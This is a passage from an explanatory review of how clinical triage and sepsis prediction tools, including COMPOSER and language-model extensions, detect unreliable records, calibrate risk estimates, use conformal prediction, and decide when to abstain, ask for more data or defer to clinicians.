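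In triage, an indicator could give the most reassuring estimates to people nobody has examined. One cautious option is to calculate both of Catoire's probabilities and ask for the reading whenever they fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The man's probabilities, 2% and 10%, fall on opposite sides of the threshold in the first department.

### Checks on a single record

The simplest detector checks the data before the model runs. It counts missing values, compares each recorded value with a plausible range and works out how old each measurement is. This catches an oxygen saturation of 970% or a blood pressure from yesterday. It misses the man's breathing rate of 16, which is wrong but within the plausible range.

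Similar checks can cover a whole department. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a dashboard that compares the median of every COMPOSER input with limits taken from the training data. The median would soon shift if a monitor started sending zeros for every patient, but a wrong breathing rate for one patient would hardly change it.

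Another detector measures how far a new record is from the training data. The developers store a sample of past records, and the software puts every variable on a common scale before calculating the distance. It flags the new record if it is further from the stored records than, say, 95% of them are from the rest. This can detect an unusual combination of values even if each value is normal on its own. It will miss the transplanted lung, though, if the model has no column for transplants and the man's other values are ordinary.

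Distance checks can also be unreliable when missing values have been imputed. Filling blanks with averages moves a record towards the centre of the data, so a nearly empty record can look more typical than a full one. The check therefore has to account for which values were imputed.

A third approach is to compare the estimates of several models, called an ensemble. Developers train each model on a different random sample of past patients, or from a different starting point, and run all of them on the new record. If five models estimate the man's risk at 2%, 4%, 9%, 15% and 24%, the training data are not enough to pin down his risk. Ensembles are good at revealing this kind of uncertainty, but they miss errors that the models share. For example, all five may estimate 2.5% because they received the same filled-in oxygen value.

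Comparing the estimates of several models can fail to reveal a gap in the data, even when the models handle that gap correctly. Suppose five models were trained on thousands of men without oxygen readings and all give an estimate of 10%. Their agreement is justified, but an oxygen reading would still change the estimate. Without an oxygen column, a model can't tell men with low oxygen from men with normal oxygen, however many more records it is trained on. Uncertainty that the nurse could reduce by taking a reading is therefore chance for that model.

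It would help if software could report whether a prediction is uncertain because of a lack of knowledge or because of randomness in the data. A case with few similar training examples might need an expert, while a noisy recording might need to be repeated. De Jong and colleagues conclude that current methods can't support this distinction for classification, the task of assigning cases to categories. Estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty tend to rise and fall together, and a lot of randomness can hide a lack of knowledge.

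A count of similar past patients is easier for a nurse to interpret. If 1 of 10 similar men needed urgent treatment, the estimate is 10%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 45%. If 100 of 1,000 did, the estimate is still 10%, but the interval runs from about 8% to 12%. The weakness is that the count depends on which characteristics are matched. Matching on age and main complaint might find thousands of men, while adding medicines and past illnesses might leave three. Even with a large count, the man's own readings could be wrong.

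All four detectors can pass a record that is badly wrong. Suppose a nurse enters a neighbouring patient's oxygen reading of 97% in the breathless man's chart. The value is in range, the row resembles thousands of others, the models agree and the count is high. The tool confidently estimates 2.5%, when the man's true reading would have produced an estimate of 40%. An unrecorded beta blocker that holds down his pulse could cause a similar error. Only somebody who looks at the patient or repeats the measurement is likely to notice.

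### How COMPOSER sets records aside

COMPOSER, which recalculates a patient's risk of sepsis every hour, combines several of these checks. Shashikumar and colleagues developed and tested it on 515,720 patients from emergency departments and intensive care units at two US academic medical centres. For each vital sign or blood test, it carries forward the last value, or fills in the average if there has never been one.

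It then gives old values less weight. If h is the number of hours since the measurement and a is a number that the model fits for each variable, the weight is

2 × (1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−a² × h / 24)))

A new reading has a weight of 1. With the parameter *a* set to 1, the weight falls to about 0.54 after a day and approaches zero as the reading gets older. COMPOSER first rescales each variable so that its average is zero, so the weighted value of an abnormal reading moves towards the average as it ages. The developers wanted to use the age of a measurement without making the model depend on how often staff take it, which differs between hospitals. This loses some of the information that a missing-value indicator captures, but should make the model work better at other hospitals.

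A patient with few recent measurements may get a low score. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that this could create false confidence if the patient has no obvious signs of sepsis. Their safeguard is abstention, in which the tool withholds its prediction for a case.

COMPOSER uses conformal prediction to test whether a new record resembles its training data. The technique is better known for producing prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers built to contain the true one at a chosen rate. The developers stored two groups of training examples, one with sepsis and one without, chosen partly to exclude records with too many gaps or large prediction errors. The software calculates how poorly a new record matches each group, then finds the share of stored examples that match their group at least as poorly. If 30 of 1,000 do, the share is 3%, below the 5% cut-off. If the share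 is at or below the cut-off for both groups, the record is labelled "indeterminate" and gets no prediction.

In the emergency departments, COMPOSER set aside 13.6–16.1% of the hourly records of patients without sepsis and 6.5–9.9% of those of patients with it. In intensive care, it set aside 24.6–27.8% and 12.4–13.9%, respectively. Typically, about 1% of patients with sepsis had every relevant hour set aside, so most got a prediction at some point.

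Shashikumar and colleagues report 78–85% fewer false alarms than an ordinary neural network at the second medical centre. This comparison can't isolate the effect of abstention, because COMPOSER also differed in how it weighted old values. The share of alarms that were correct barely changed, at 24.3% against 23.0% in intensive care. That is hard to reconcile with so large a fall in false alarms. Setting records aside also didn't remove the differences between hospitals. With the same threshold, COMPOSER identified 78.1% of septic hours in the first centre's emergency test data and 70.5% in the second's.

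A more basic limit for triage is that, as the developers say, it is "not readily obvious" how a user should treat an indeterminate case differently from one with a low score. They suggest separating indeterminate cases by score and by the amount of missing data, so that some could lead to a recommendation for more blood tests. In the version that Boussina and colleagues put into use, nurses received an alert only when a score passed the threshold. The tool gives no score for an indeterminate record, so the nurse would presumably see nothing, just as for a low-risk patient. This reduces false alarms, but it is not conservative in the sense used for triage.

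### Deaths before and after

Boussina and colleagues switched on the alerts at two emergency departments in San Diego in December 2022. They compared the 1,152 patients who had sepsis in the next five months with 5,065 from the two years before. Hospital mortality was 9.5% after the change, compared with the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted without the alerts. After the change, 53.4% of patients received the full recommended set of sepsis treatments, compared with an expected 48.4%.

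Much of the apparent reduction in deaths depends on that prediction. Mortality before the change was 10.3%, so the observed fall was about 0.8 percentage points. The other 1.1 points come from the model's prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. That may be right, since the model allowed for season, age, illness and crowding, but the study had no comparison group of patients treated at the same time without the alerts. The fall was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals, and the study did not examine harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics. It also tested the alerts as a whole, so it can't show whether the indeterminate label helped. Clairyon (2026) now includes COMPOSER in its commercial range.

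### Reading the notes of borderline cases

Clinicians' notes may contain some of what is missing from the columns. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, added a language model to COMPOSER to look for it. If the risk score is 0.75 or more, the alert goes out as before. If it is between 0.5 and 0.75, Mixtral 8x7B, an open-source language model, searches the notes for signs such as fever, confusion or a suspected bacterial infection. It answers each question three times, and the majority answer is used. A separate calculation then ranks severe sepsis against 18 conditions that can resemble it. The alert goes out only if severe sepsis is in the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

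The researchers ran the system on 754 emergency visits in 2024 without showing the results to staff. It detected 70.8% of sepsis cases, the same as COMPOSER alone, while the share of alerts that were correct rose from 25.1% to 58.2%. In a 20-bed unit, false alarms would fall from about one every hour and a half to one every six hours.

These figures are probably too favourable. According to the paper, an alert for a patient with sepsis counted as correct if severe sepsis was anywhere in the top five, but an alert for a patient without sepsis counted as false only if severe sepsis ranked first. Nurses could therefore receive false alarms that the study did not count. The study also included only patients who had scored above 0.5 at least once, so it left out anyone whose missing data had kept the score low.

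The notes are also incomplete. The language model had to label each sign "Yes" or "No", with no option for "not recorded", so a symptom nobody asked about could get the same label as one the patient denied. Prompting the model three times reduces random variation but can't supply the missing information. Newer language models would probably process the notes more accurately, but they would have the same problem.

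The extension and the indeterminate label also deal with different kinds of doubt. A score of 0.6 is uncertain because it is close to the threshold, and the data behind it may be complete. The language model does not process the notes of patients whose records COMPOSER has set aside as unfamiliar, although the notes may add most for those patients.

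## Stating how sure the model is

A patient with a COMPOSER score of 0.6 probably has much less than a 60% chance of sepsis, since only about a quarter of COMPOSER's alerts in the 2024 test were correct. A score can rank patients usefully without being a probability, but the decision threshold requires a probability.

### What a 5% risk should mean

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of 100 patients with an estimated risk of 5%, about five should turn out to have an emergency. If 12 do, the model is probably underestimating the risk for patients like these.

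Chance makes this hard to check at low risks. Even if the true risk is exactly 5%, a group of 100 could easily include from 1 to 10 emergencies. A group of 1,000 would usually include between 37 and 63, an observed rate of 3.7% to 6.3%. That range includes the 4.8% threshold from the earlier examples.

Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) noted in *Calibration* that studies assess calibration far less often than discrimination, the ranking ability that the c-statistic measures. According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models for heart surgery, studies of machine-learning models still omit calibration more often than any other measure.

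### Good ranking with wrong probabilities

If a software error halved every estimate, the patients would stay in the same order and the c-statistic would not change. But a patient with an 8% risk would appear to have a 4% risk and would wait when he should have been escalated.

Models that rank patients equally well can give quite different risk estimates. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* compared five models for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. Their c-statistics, which measure ranking, ranged only from 0.81 to 0.84, but two models were clearly miscalibrated. One overestimated and the other underestimated risk in parts of the range.

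Triage data show the same thing on a larger scale. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Predicting Hospital Admission at Emergency Department Triage*, Dave, Robert and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on 526,145 visits to two Montreal hospitals, 17.4% of which ended in admission. They reported the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for admission, 0 for discharge), so lower is better. Predicting a 17.4% chance of admission for every patient would score 0.174 × 0.826, or about 0.144.

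| Model | C-statistic | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.861 | 0.121 |
| LightGBM | 0.857 | 0.168 |
| Larger neural network | 0.842 | 0.113 |
| The same 17.4% for everyone | 0.500 | 0.144 |

LightGBM ranked patients almost as well as any model in the study, but its probabilities, like those of three other models, were worse than using no model. One likely cause is that the researchers gave admissions extra weight during training to keep the models from favouring the more common outcome. This weighting can push the estimates up. Dave and colleagues chose XGBoost as their main model because it ranked patients best, and found that it overestimated the chance of admission at higher risks.

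Calibration can also get worse while ranking stays almost as good. When Dave and colleagues trained a model on visits from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on visits from 2022, the c-statistic fell only from 0.861 to 0.853, but log loss, another penalty for wrong probabilities, rose from 0.379 to 0.447. They think hospitals admitted fewer borderline patients after the pandemic began, so a model trained mostly on pre-pandemic visits overestimated the need for beds.

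### Errors that cancel out

A model can be calibrated overall but give every patient the wrong risk estimate. Suppose it gives 1,000 patients a 4% risk of being an emergency, and 40 of them turn out to be emergencies, as predicted. If 750 are younger patients with 15 emergencies and 250 are older patients with 25, the true risk is 2% for the younger group and 10% for the older group. All 1,000 wait because 4% is below the threshold, although the older patients' true risk is well above it.

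Errors at high and low risks can also cancel out. Suppose another model gives 900 patients a 2% risk and 100 patients a 50% risk, which adds up to 68 expected emergencies. If 68 happen, the total is exactly right, even if 45 of them are among the 900, whose true risk is then 5%, and only 23 are among the 100. Only the 900 patients' triage depends on the estimate, because the other 100 would get a bed at either 50% or 23%. The gap between 2% and 5% is easy to overlook on a graph that runs from 0 to 100%.

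The simplest repair is to shift all the estimates together. If p is the model's estimate, the corrected one is

1 / (1 + exp(−(log(p / (1 − p)) + b)))

where developers choose b so that the average estimate matches the observed rate in a sample of local patients. With b = −1, an estimate of 10% becomes 3.9% and one of 50% becomes 27%. The shift keeps patients in the same order, so it can't separate older from younger patients when the model has given them all 4%. That would take a separate correction for each group, or a better model.

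### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction, which COMPOSER uses to spot unfamiliar records, can also turn a probability into a prediction set. Suppose a hospital has records of 99 past emergencies that the model was not trained on, and tolerates missing 10% of emergencies.

1. Run the model on each of the 99 and note the probability it gave to "emergency".
2. Score each case as one minus that probability. A case at 0.60 scores 0.40, while a case at 0.02, which the model got badly wrong, scores 0.98.
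3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. The position is (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90, rounded up where the result is not a whole number.
4. If that score is 0.93, include "emergency" in a new patient's set whenever its probability is at least 0.07.

A new patient at 0.09 therefore keeps "emergency" in his set.

If the new patient is an emergency and comparable to the other 99, his score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places when all the scores are sorted. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case his set includes "emergency". This holds even if the model is bad. A bad model gives many past emergencies a low probability, which lowers the cut-off until "emergency" is in nearly every patient's set.

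Developers can repeat the steps with past patients who were not emergencies. If "not an emergency" then enters the set whenever the probability of an emergency is 0.20 or less, there are three possible results:

| Probability of an emergency | Prediction set | Cautious choice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.07 | Not an emergency | Leave in the queue |
| 0.07 to 0.20 | Both | Escalate |
| Above 0.20 | Emergency | Escalate |

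A cautious rule uses the most urgent member of the set, so the patient at 0.09 is escalated. On a five-level scale, a patient whose set contained levels 2 and 3 would be placed at level 2. If the order of the cut-offs were reversed, some patients would get an empty set, which is a reason for a person to review the case.

With only two possible answers, the cautious rule amounts to a single threshold of 7%, which can differ from the threshold based on costs, here 4.8%. If the model is well calibrated, a patient at 6% should be escalated on the basis of costs, but his set contains only "not an emergency". Nobody considered the cost of a missed emergency when choosing 10% as the tolerated miss rate. The hospital could lower that rate until the two thresholds matched.

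Conformal prediction has the advantage of not depending on calibrated probabilities. If a software error halved every estimate, including those for the 99 past cases, the cut-off would fall to 0.035 and the same patients would keep "emergency" in their sets, whereas the cost formula would give wrong results.

### What the 90% covers

The guarantee is that, on average, at least 90% of emergencies comparable to the past ones will have "emergency" in their set. In a department with 300 emergencies among 10,000 arrivals, that still allows about 30 of those emergencies to be cleared.

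The guarantee does not apply to the breathless man in particular. If his estimated risk is 2.5% based on a filled-in oxygen reading, his set will contain only "not an emergency". If he has pneumonia and needs urgent care, he is one of the misses the guarantee allows. A cleared patient's chance of being an emergency depends on how common emergencies are and how many other patients the tool clears, so a set calibrated at 90% does not mean that this chance is 10%.

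The words "on average" also apply to the choice of past cases. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, point out that the promised rate is an average over many calibration samples, while a hospital usually calibrates once and then uses the result for many patients. When they calibrated on samples of 10 microscope images of colon tissue with a target of 90%, 19% of the samples gave coverage (the share of cases whose set contains the true answer) below 85%. The problem disappeared with samples of 200. For the 99 emergencies in the example, the same theory gives about a 6% chance of coverage below 85%.

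Coverage can also differ between subgroups. In forecasts of Alzheimer's disease, *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found coverage above the target for the majority, whose course was easy to predict, and below it for high-risk minorities such as carriers of APOE4, a gene variant linked to the disease. The two errors cancelled out in the overall rate. Calibrating each group separately can correct this, but it leaves fewer past cases for each group. If a hospital split its 99 emergencies into five age groups, each would have about 20, and the luck that Kladny and colleagues describe would matter much more.

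Distribution shift removes the guarantee, because new patients are no longer comparable to the past ones. Yang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Patient Selection in Sepsis Clinical Trials Design*, predicted whether patients with sepsis would die quickly, stay ill or recover. They calibrated the model separately for each outcome at one Boston hospital, then applied it to patients from other US hospitals. With a tolerated error rate of 25%, the prediction sets left out the correct outcome for 23.0% of patients in Boston and 34.3% elsewhere. The error rate did not rise for every outcome. At a tolerated rate of 10%, the error rate among outside patients was 13.6% for those who recovered but only 2.9% for those who died quickly. The two databases defined the start of sepsis differently, which may explain some of the change.

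A tool can also reach its coverage target by giving many patients a set that contains every possible answer. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) used recordings of electrical activity in the womb and reported coverage close to the 90% target. But 72.7% of the sets contained both "preterm" and "not preterm". A set with both answers always counts as correct, so coverage means little without the share of patients who got a single answer.

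### When emergencies are rare

The worked example set the cut-off for "emergency" using only past emergencies. Basic conformal prediction instead sets one cut-off from all past patients, which guarantees 90% coverage across all patients taken together. If 3% of patients are emergencies, a tool could label every patient "not an emergency" and be right 97% of the time, exceeding the guaranteed rate while missing every emergency.

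Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, give the general limit. If α is the tolerated error rate and π is the share of patients with the event, pooled calibration guarantees coverage among those patients of only

max(0, 1 − α / π)

At a 10% error rate, this is zero unless more than 10% of patients have the event, and it reaches 50% only when 20% of patients have it.

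Li and colleagues showed the failure in data on 123 people with lung cancer, 28 of whom died within two years. A pooled rule applied to one model's original estimates sent every patient to a human reviewer. They then used the shift described above to match the estimates to the local death rate. Human review fell to 42.5% of patients, and overall coverage barely changed, from 91.7% to 91.0%. The correction would have looked successful to anyone checking only workload and overall coverage, but coverage among the people who died fell from 100% to 61%, and the other 39% would have been cleared without review.

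Calibrating deaths separately reduced that 39% to 1.7%, but sent 95.6% of patients to review. This was partly because the calibration samples had only about seven deaths on average. With a 10% tolerated miss rate, the method needs at least nine, and with fewer it includes death in every prediction set. Larger samples, with about 14 deaths, still sent 85% of patients to review.

Nine past emergencies is a low minimum, because with fewer than 19 the cut-off is the lowest probability that the model gave to any of them, and a single odd case can decide it. At a miss rate of 1%, which many departments would consider more reasonable, the minimum is 99. The percentages come from one small group of patients and an outcome two years away, so they may not carry over to triage, but the minimum counts will because they follow from the arithmetic.

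### A triage model that can answer "Don't know"

Abdulai, Storm and Ehrlich (2025) report the largest test of this approach at triage in *I don't know*. They used 560,486 adult visits to three emergency departments between 2014 and 2017 to predict whether each patient would be admitted or sent home. Their model could answer "Don't know" when it was too uncertain, and they tested it on a random sample of 56,000 visits.

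| | Share answered "Don't know" | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | None | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Confidence set at 60% | 4.9% | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Confidence set at 90% | 34.5% | 0.88 | 0.99 |

At the 90% setting, the model made no prediction for about 19,300 of the 56,000 visits. Among the rest, it wrongly predicted admission for only 1% of the patients who were sent home (a specificity of 99%). The more worrying error in triage is predicting discharge for a patient whom doctors admit, and the model did this for 12% of the admitted patients in this group (a sensitivity of 88%).

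The model answered fewer of the hard cases, so its better figures don't mean that it had learned anything new about the patients. Almost any reasonable model looks more accurate when the cases it is least sure of are removed, so a fairer comparison would be with an ordinary model that withheld the same number of answers. The random test sample also came from the same hospitals and years as the training data, and a conformal guarantee is most likely to hold under those conditions.

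Admission is also only a rough proxy for urgency. *Predicting hospital admission at emergency department triage using machine learning* (Hong, Haimovich and Taylor, 2018) describes what appear to be the same 560,486 visits. Doctors admitted 55.0% of patients at ESI level 2 and 29.1% of those at level 3, so nearly half of the high-risk patients at level 2 went home. Someone with a severe allergic reaction may need treatment within minutes but be well enough to leave that evening. A model could be confident and correct in predicting that patient's discharge, but it would be dangerous to use the prediction as triage advice.

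### Early death predicted from clinical notes

Language models raise a further difficulty because they produce text, from which a developer has to extract a probability. Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, tried this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The patients had acute kidney failure and had reached intensive care through the emergency department. The researchers gave the model each patient's notes from the first 24 hours and asked for a one-word answer, "Yes" or "No", on whether the patient was at risk of dying in hospital. They repeated this 30 times per patient and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the possible words.

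On its own, GPT-4o did little better than chance. It answered "Yes" for 93% of the patients who died, but correctly answered "No" for only 13% of the survivors. The wording of the question may be partly responsible, because somebody in intensive care with kidney failure is at risk of death even if they go on to survive, so "Yes" is defensible for many survivors.

Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues then applied conformal prediction with a single pooled cut-off and a 90% target. They used 1,354 records, half for calibration and half for testing, with equal numbers of deaths and survivors. Overall coverage met the target at 90.4%, but it was 99.7% for patients who died and 81.1% for survivors. Of all prediction sets, 67.1% contained both outcomes.

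A clinician would be most inclined to act on the remaining sets, which contain a single answer. Every error must be among them, because a set with both outcomes can't be wrong and no set was empty. About 29% of the single answers were therefore wrong. Of every 100 survivors, about 20 got a single answer, which was wrongly "death" for 19 of them. Fewer than 1 patient in 100 got "survived" alone, so the tool could hardly ever have reassured anyone.

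Performance would be worse on an ordinary mix of patients. In the full group the researchers sampled from, 19.3% died. If coverage within each outcome stayed the same, overall coverage would fall to about 85%, and more than six in ten patients for whom the model's only answer was "death" would survive. Calibrating separately for each outcome should restore the coverage of survivors, but with a model this weak, it would mainly do so by adding "survived" to more sets. A newer language model might rank patients better and give more single answers, but developers would still have to calibrate it on a realistic mix.

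GPT-4o's errors also varied with the length of the notes. Notes for the deaths it missed averaged 461 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 1,376 for the deaths it identified. Among survivors, the notes it got right averaged 922 tokens, compared with 1,812 for those it got wrong. In both groups, the model was more likely to answer "No" when the record was short. Length carries some information about risk, because long notes often describe more treatment and more complications. But a record can also be short because nobody has had time to write much yet, and for those patients the model's estimate tends to be too reassuring when it should prompt more caution.

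## What the tool does when unsure: ask, hand over or escalate

When a tool detects a short or patchy record, it can show its estimate with a warning or prompt the nurse for one more fact, such as an oxygen reading. It can also hand the case to a named person or process (called deferral) or escalate the patient by default. Each response has drawbacks, and the best choice depends on what is missing and who is free to help.

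### What a second opinion is worth

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should refuse to answer. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and a refusal costs c. As *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule, the system should refuse whenever

probability of the likeliest answer ≤ 1 − c

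The system should answer or refuse depending on which does less harm on average. If an error counts as 1, the average harm of answering is one minus the probability that the likeliest answer is correct. If a refusal is a tenth as harmful as an error, the system should answer only when that probability is above 90%.

In triage, the two errors do different amounts of harm. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives a more general rule, which is to find the answer with the lowest expected loss and refuse if refusing has a lower one. Take the earlier figures for loss, 20 for a missed emergency and 1 for a needless escalation, and suppose a quick review by a senior nurse has a loss of 0.3, including the delay. For a patient with risk p, the expected loss is 20p for the queue, 1 − p for a bed and 0.3 for a review. Review has the lowest expected loss for every risk between 1.5%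 and 70%.

That range could include many of the patients waiting, but it narrows when senior nurses are busy. If the penalty for a review is 0.8, review is the best option only between 4% and 20%, and if the penalty is above about 0.95, review is never worthwhile.

The calculation also assumes that the senior nurse is always right. If she misses 1 in 10 emergencies and needlessly escalates 1 in 10 other patients, the expected loss from a review is 0.4 + 1.9p, including 0.3 for her time, where p is the probability of an emergency. Review then has the lowest expected loss only when p is between about 2.2% and 21%. Given how often nurses assign the wrong ESI level, the true error rate is probably higher than 1 in 10.

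With this more realistic reviewer, the options for the breathless man, whose risk is 10% without an oxygen reading, are:

| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Leave him in the queue | 2.00 |
| Escalate by default | 0.90 |
| Hand him to the senior nurse | 0.59 |
| Take the reading, then choose the queue or a bed | 0.52 |

Taking the reading is the best choice if the time and delay involved add less than 0.07 to the loss. A warning has no row because its loss depends on what the nurse does next. The loss is 0.52 if the warning prompts her to pick up the sensor and 2.00 if she leaves the man in the queue anyway.

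The fully tested woman has the same risk but no missing reading, so she should go to the senior nurse, or to a bed if that nurse is unavailable.

### Why a single confidence cut-off is unsafe

A simpler design is for the tool to abstain whenever its confidence, the probability of its most likely answer, is below a fixed level such as 90%. If the tool gives a 94% probability that a patient is not an emergency, it would not abstain, even though the remaining 6% risk is above the 4.8% threshold for escalation. Leaving 100 such patients in the queue would result in a total loss of 120, compared with 94 for giving them all beds and about 51 for sending them all to the senior nurse.

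The cut-off also sends the wrong patients for review. Confidence is lowest for a patient with a 50% risk, but that patient should go straight to a bed, with an expected loss of 0.50. A review would raise the loss to 1.35, mainly because the senior nurse might wrongly send the patient back to the queue. For a patient with a 5% risk, confidence is 95%, yet a review would cut the expected loss from 0.95 to about 0.50.

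One remedy is to set a separate cut-off for each answer. If the reviewer were infallible, "not an emergency" would need a probability of at least 98.5%, while "emergency" would need only 70%. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposes separate cut-offs for another reason: Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors. Its tests used remote-sensing images, so they are weak evidence of how much separate cut-offs would help in triage.

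Errors in the probabilities are a practical problem for every triage tool. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, warns against applying Chow's rule directly to confidence scores estimated from data. If the lower cut-off were 1.5% and the tool put a patient's risk at 1.4% when it was really 2.8%, he would miss the review he needed.

Hospitals may also find it hard to assign a cost to each review. They can instead decide how many cases staff have time to review and let the tool answer the rest, an approach called selective prediction. The tool still has to select the right cases to hand over.

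### When the human is likely to do better

Chow's rule charges the same price for every refusal, but a reviewer will be better at judging some patients than others. Learning to defer takes this into account by training the tool on records of human decisions as well as on patient outcomes. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that, if all errors cost the same, a tool should hand over a case whenever

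probability of the model's likeliest answer ≤ probability that the expert is right

Suppose the model gives its answer an 85% probability. If nurses are right for 90% of similar patients, the nurse should decide, but if they are right for only 80%, the tool should use the model's answer. When some errors do more harm than others, the tool should compare the expected harm from the model's best choice with that from the nurse's decision.

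The nurse may have information that the model lacks. For example, she can see that the breathless man's lips are blue, even if the record has no column for it. Even without that information, the tool can learn that nurses do well with patients like him. But nurses often under-triage 85-year-olds with abdominal pain, so handing such a patient over to them might achieve little.

Developers can build such a tool by training one model to predict the outcome and another to predict when the expert will be right, then comparing their probabilities. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail. In their example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups, and a simple model trained on both groups fits neither. It would be better to fit the model to the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. In 200 simulated trials of this kind, training the prediction and the handover together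 improved accuracy by an average of 6.4 percentage points.

The improvement was smaller with human labels for everyday photographs. A person working alone labelled about 95.2% of the photographs correctly. Adding a model with separately trained probabilities gave 95.1%, and joint training gave 96.3%. Joint training also halved the person's work, because the model labelled 52% of the photographs itself and got 99.2% of those right.

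Handing cases over can also make error rates more uneven across groups. In another experiment, a classifier wrongly flagged harmless tweets as hateful or offensive about 23 percentage points more often when they were in African-American English. Mozannar and Sontag paired it with a simulated moderator whose gap was 3 points. When the two separately trained probabilities determined who judged each tweet, the combined gap grew to 45 points. A hospital would therefore need to check error rates by patient group for the tool and its staff together, since checking each alone could miss the problem.

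Most of the experts in these experiments were simulated. A triage version would need many cases, each with a reliable outcome and a judgement that staff recorded before seeing the tool's. It would also need updating as staff changed.

### Scoring records and text separately

*CRS-Triage* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a selective triage model that rates the reliability of a patient's data before using it. The model predicts one of five urgency levels from the text of the patient's complaint and from structured records such as age, vital signs and how the patient arrived.

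The reliability of the records is the weighted share of columns that contain a value, with weights that the model learns:

total weight of the filled columns / total weight of all columns

For example, if oxygen saturation had a weight of 3 and seven other columns each had a weight of 1, the breathless man's record would score 7/10 without his oxygen reading. The model scores the text by its length and by how strongly it alone indicates one level.

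It then compares the predictions from the two sources. Suppose the man's recorded vital signs suggest level 4, but his complaint, "can't catch my breath", suggests level 2. The disagreement lowers the confidence score, and if the score falls below a chosen cut-off, the tool defers the case for further assessment. This could catch his wrongly recorded breathing rate of 16, which a count of missing values would miss. But if the wrong value agreed with the text, the record would still look reliable.

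During training, each level of under-triage counted three times as much as each level of over-triage. Qiang and colleagues tested the model on two sets of emergency department records, the larger with 418,100 adult visits. When it had to answer every case in the larger set, it under-triaged 9.6% of patients, compared with 13.1% for a simpler model that also combined records and text. They also tried other penalties:

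| Penalty for under-triage relative to over-triage | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 12.6% |
| 2 | 10.8% | 14.1% |
| 3 | 9.6% | 15.1% |
| 5 | 8.0% | 18.5% |

With equal penalties, the new model under-triaged almost as many patients as the simpler one, so most of its advantage on this measure probably came from the threefold penalty. The reliability scores also contributed, since under-triage would have been 11.1% at that penalty without them.

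For every 1,000 patients, raising the penalty from 1 to 3 meant 34 fewer were under-triaged and 25 more were over-triaged. Raising it from 3 to 5 avoided another 16 cases of under-triage but added 34 of over-triage, about two for each case avoided. Many cases of under-triage are probably not missed emergencies, since placing a level 4 patient at level 5 also counts. If they all were, and each did 20 times as much harm as a case of over-triage, the second increase would be well worthwhile. The trade-off was similar in the second set of records, where under-triage fell from 14.7% to 11.2% and over-triage rose from 13.9% to 16.3% at the threefold penalty.

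The model was more accurate when it could hand over the least reliable fifth of cases. In the larger set, it under-triaged 4.7% of the patients it still answered, compared with the 9.6% it would have under-triaged if it had answered them all. Of every 1,000 patients, the 200 it handed over included about 58 of the 96 it would have under-triaged, three times as many as a random fifth would contain.

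The reliability scores added less to this result than the overall figures suggest. A simpler rule that handed over the cases with the highest expected penalty left 5.1% of answered patients under-triaged. The difference is about three patients per 1,000 arrivals.

Qiang and colleagues used past records and did not test whether staff would have triaged the 200 patients correctly after the handover. The model was also trained on the triage levels in those records, including the mistakes.

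### Asking for one more fact

Asking was the easiest option in the breathless man's case because the missing fact was obvious and the nurse knew what each result would mean. A language model may have to work out which fact is missing and what each result would mean. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested three models on 50 synthetic patients with 49 different conditions. They presented each patient with 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the evidence revealed, which made 200 test cases.

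In each case, the model could diagnose the patient, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician. It was not told how much evidence was hidden. If it asked, it chose a question from a list of the hidden facts and received the recorded answer, after which it had to diagnose or defer. The models' first choices differed widely:

| Model | Diagnosed | Asked | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% |
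| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |

The models disagreed on which action to take in 137 of the 200 cases. The data don't record which action was correct, so the table can't show which model was safest. Some of the disagreement may come from the settings, since GPT ran with its reasoning turned off. But if a hospital switched models, the number of cases sent to clinicians could change greatly even if its patients didn't change.

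Yang and Wu also tested Qwen's questions. In 105 cases, they compared the fact it chose with one picked at random. Qwen made a diagnosis in 67.6% of cases after its chosen fact and in 57.1% after the random one. It was correct in 43.8% of all cases with its chosen fact and 38.1% with the random one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its own questions may have made it more likely to make a diagnosis, but when it made one, it was right about two-thirds of the time in both conditions.

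They also compared this version of Qwen with one that could only diagnose or abstain:

| Final result in 200 cases | Diagnose or abstain | Diagnose, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| Abstained or deferred | 63 | 67 |
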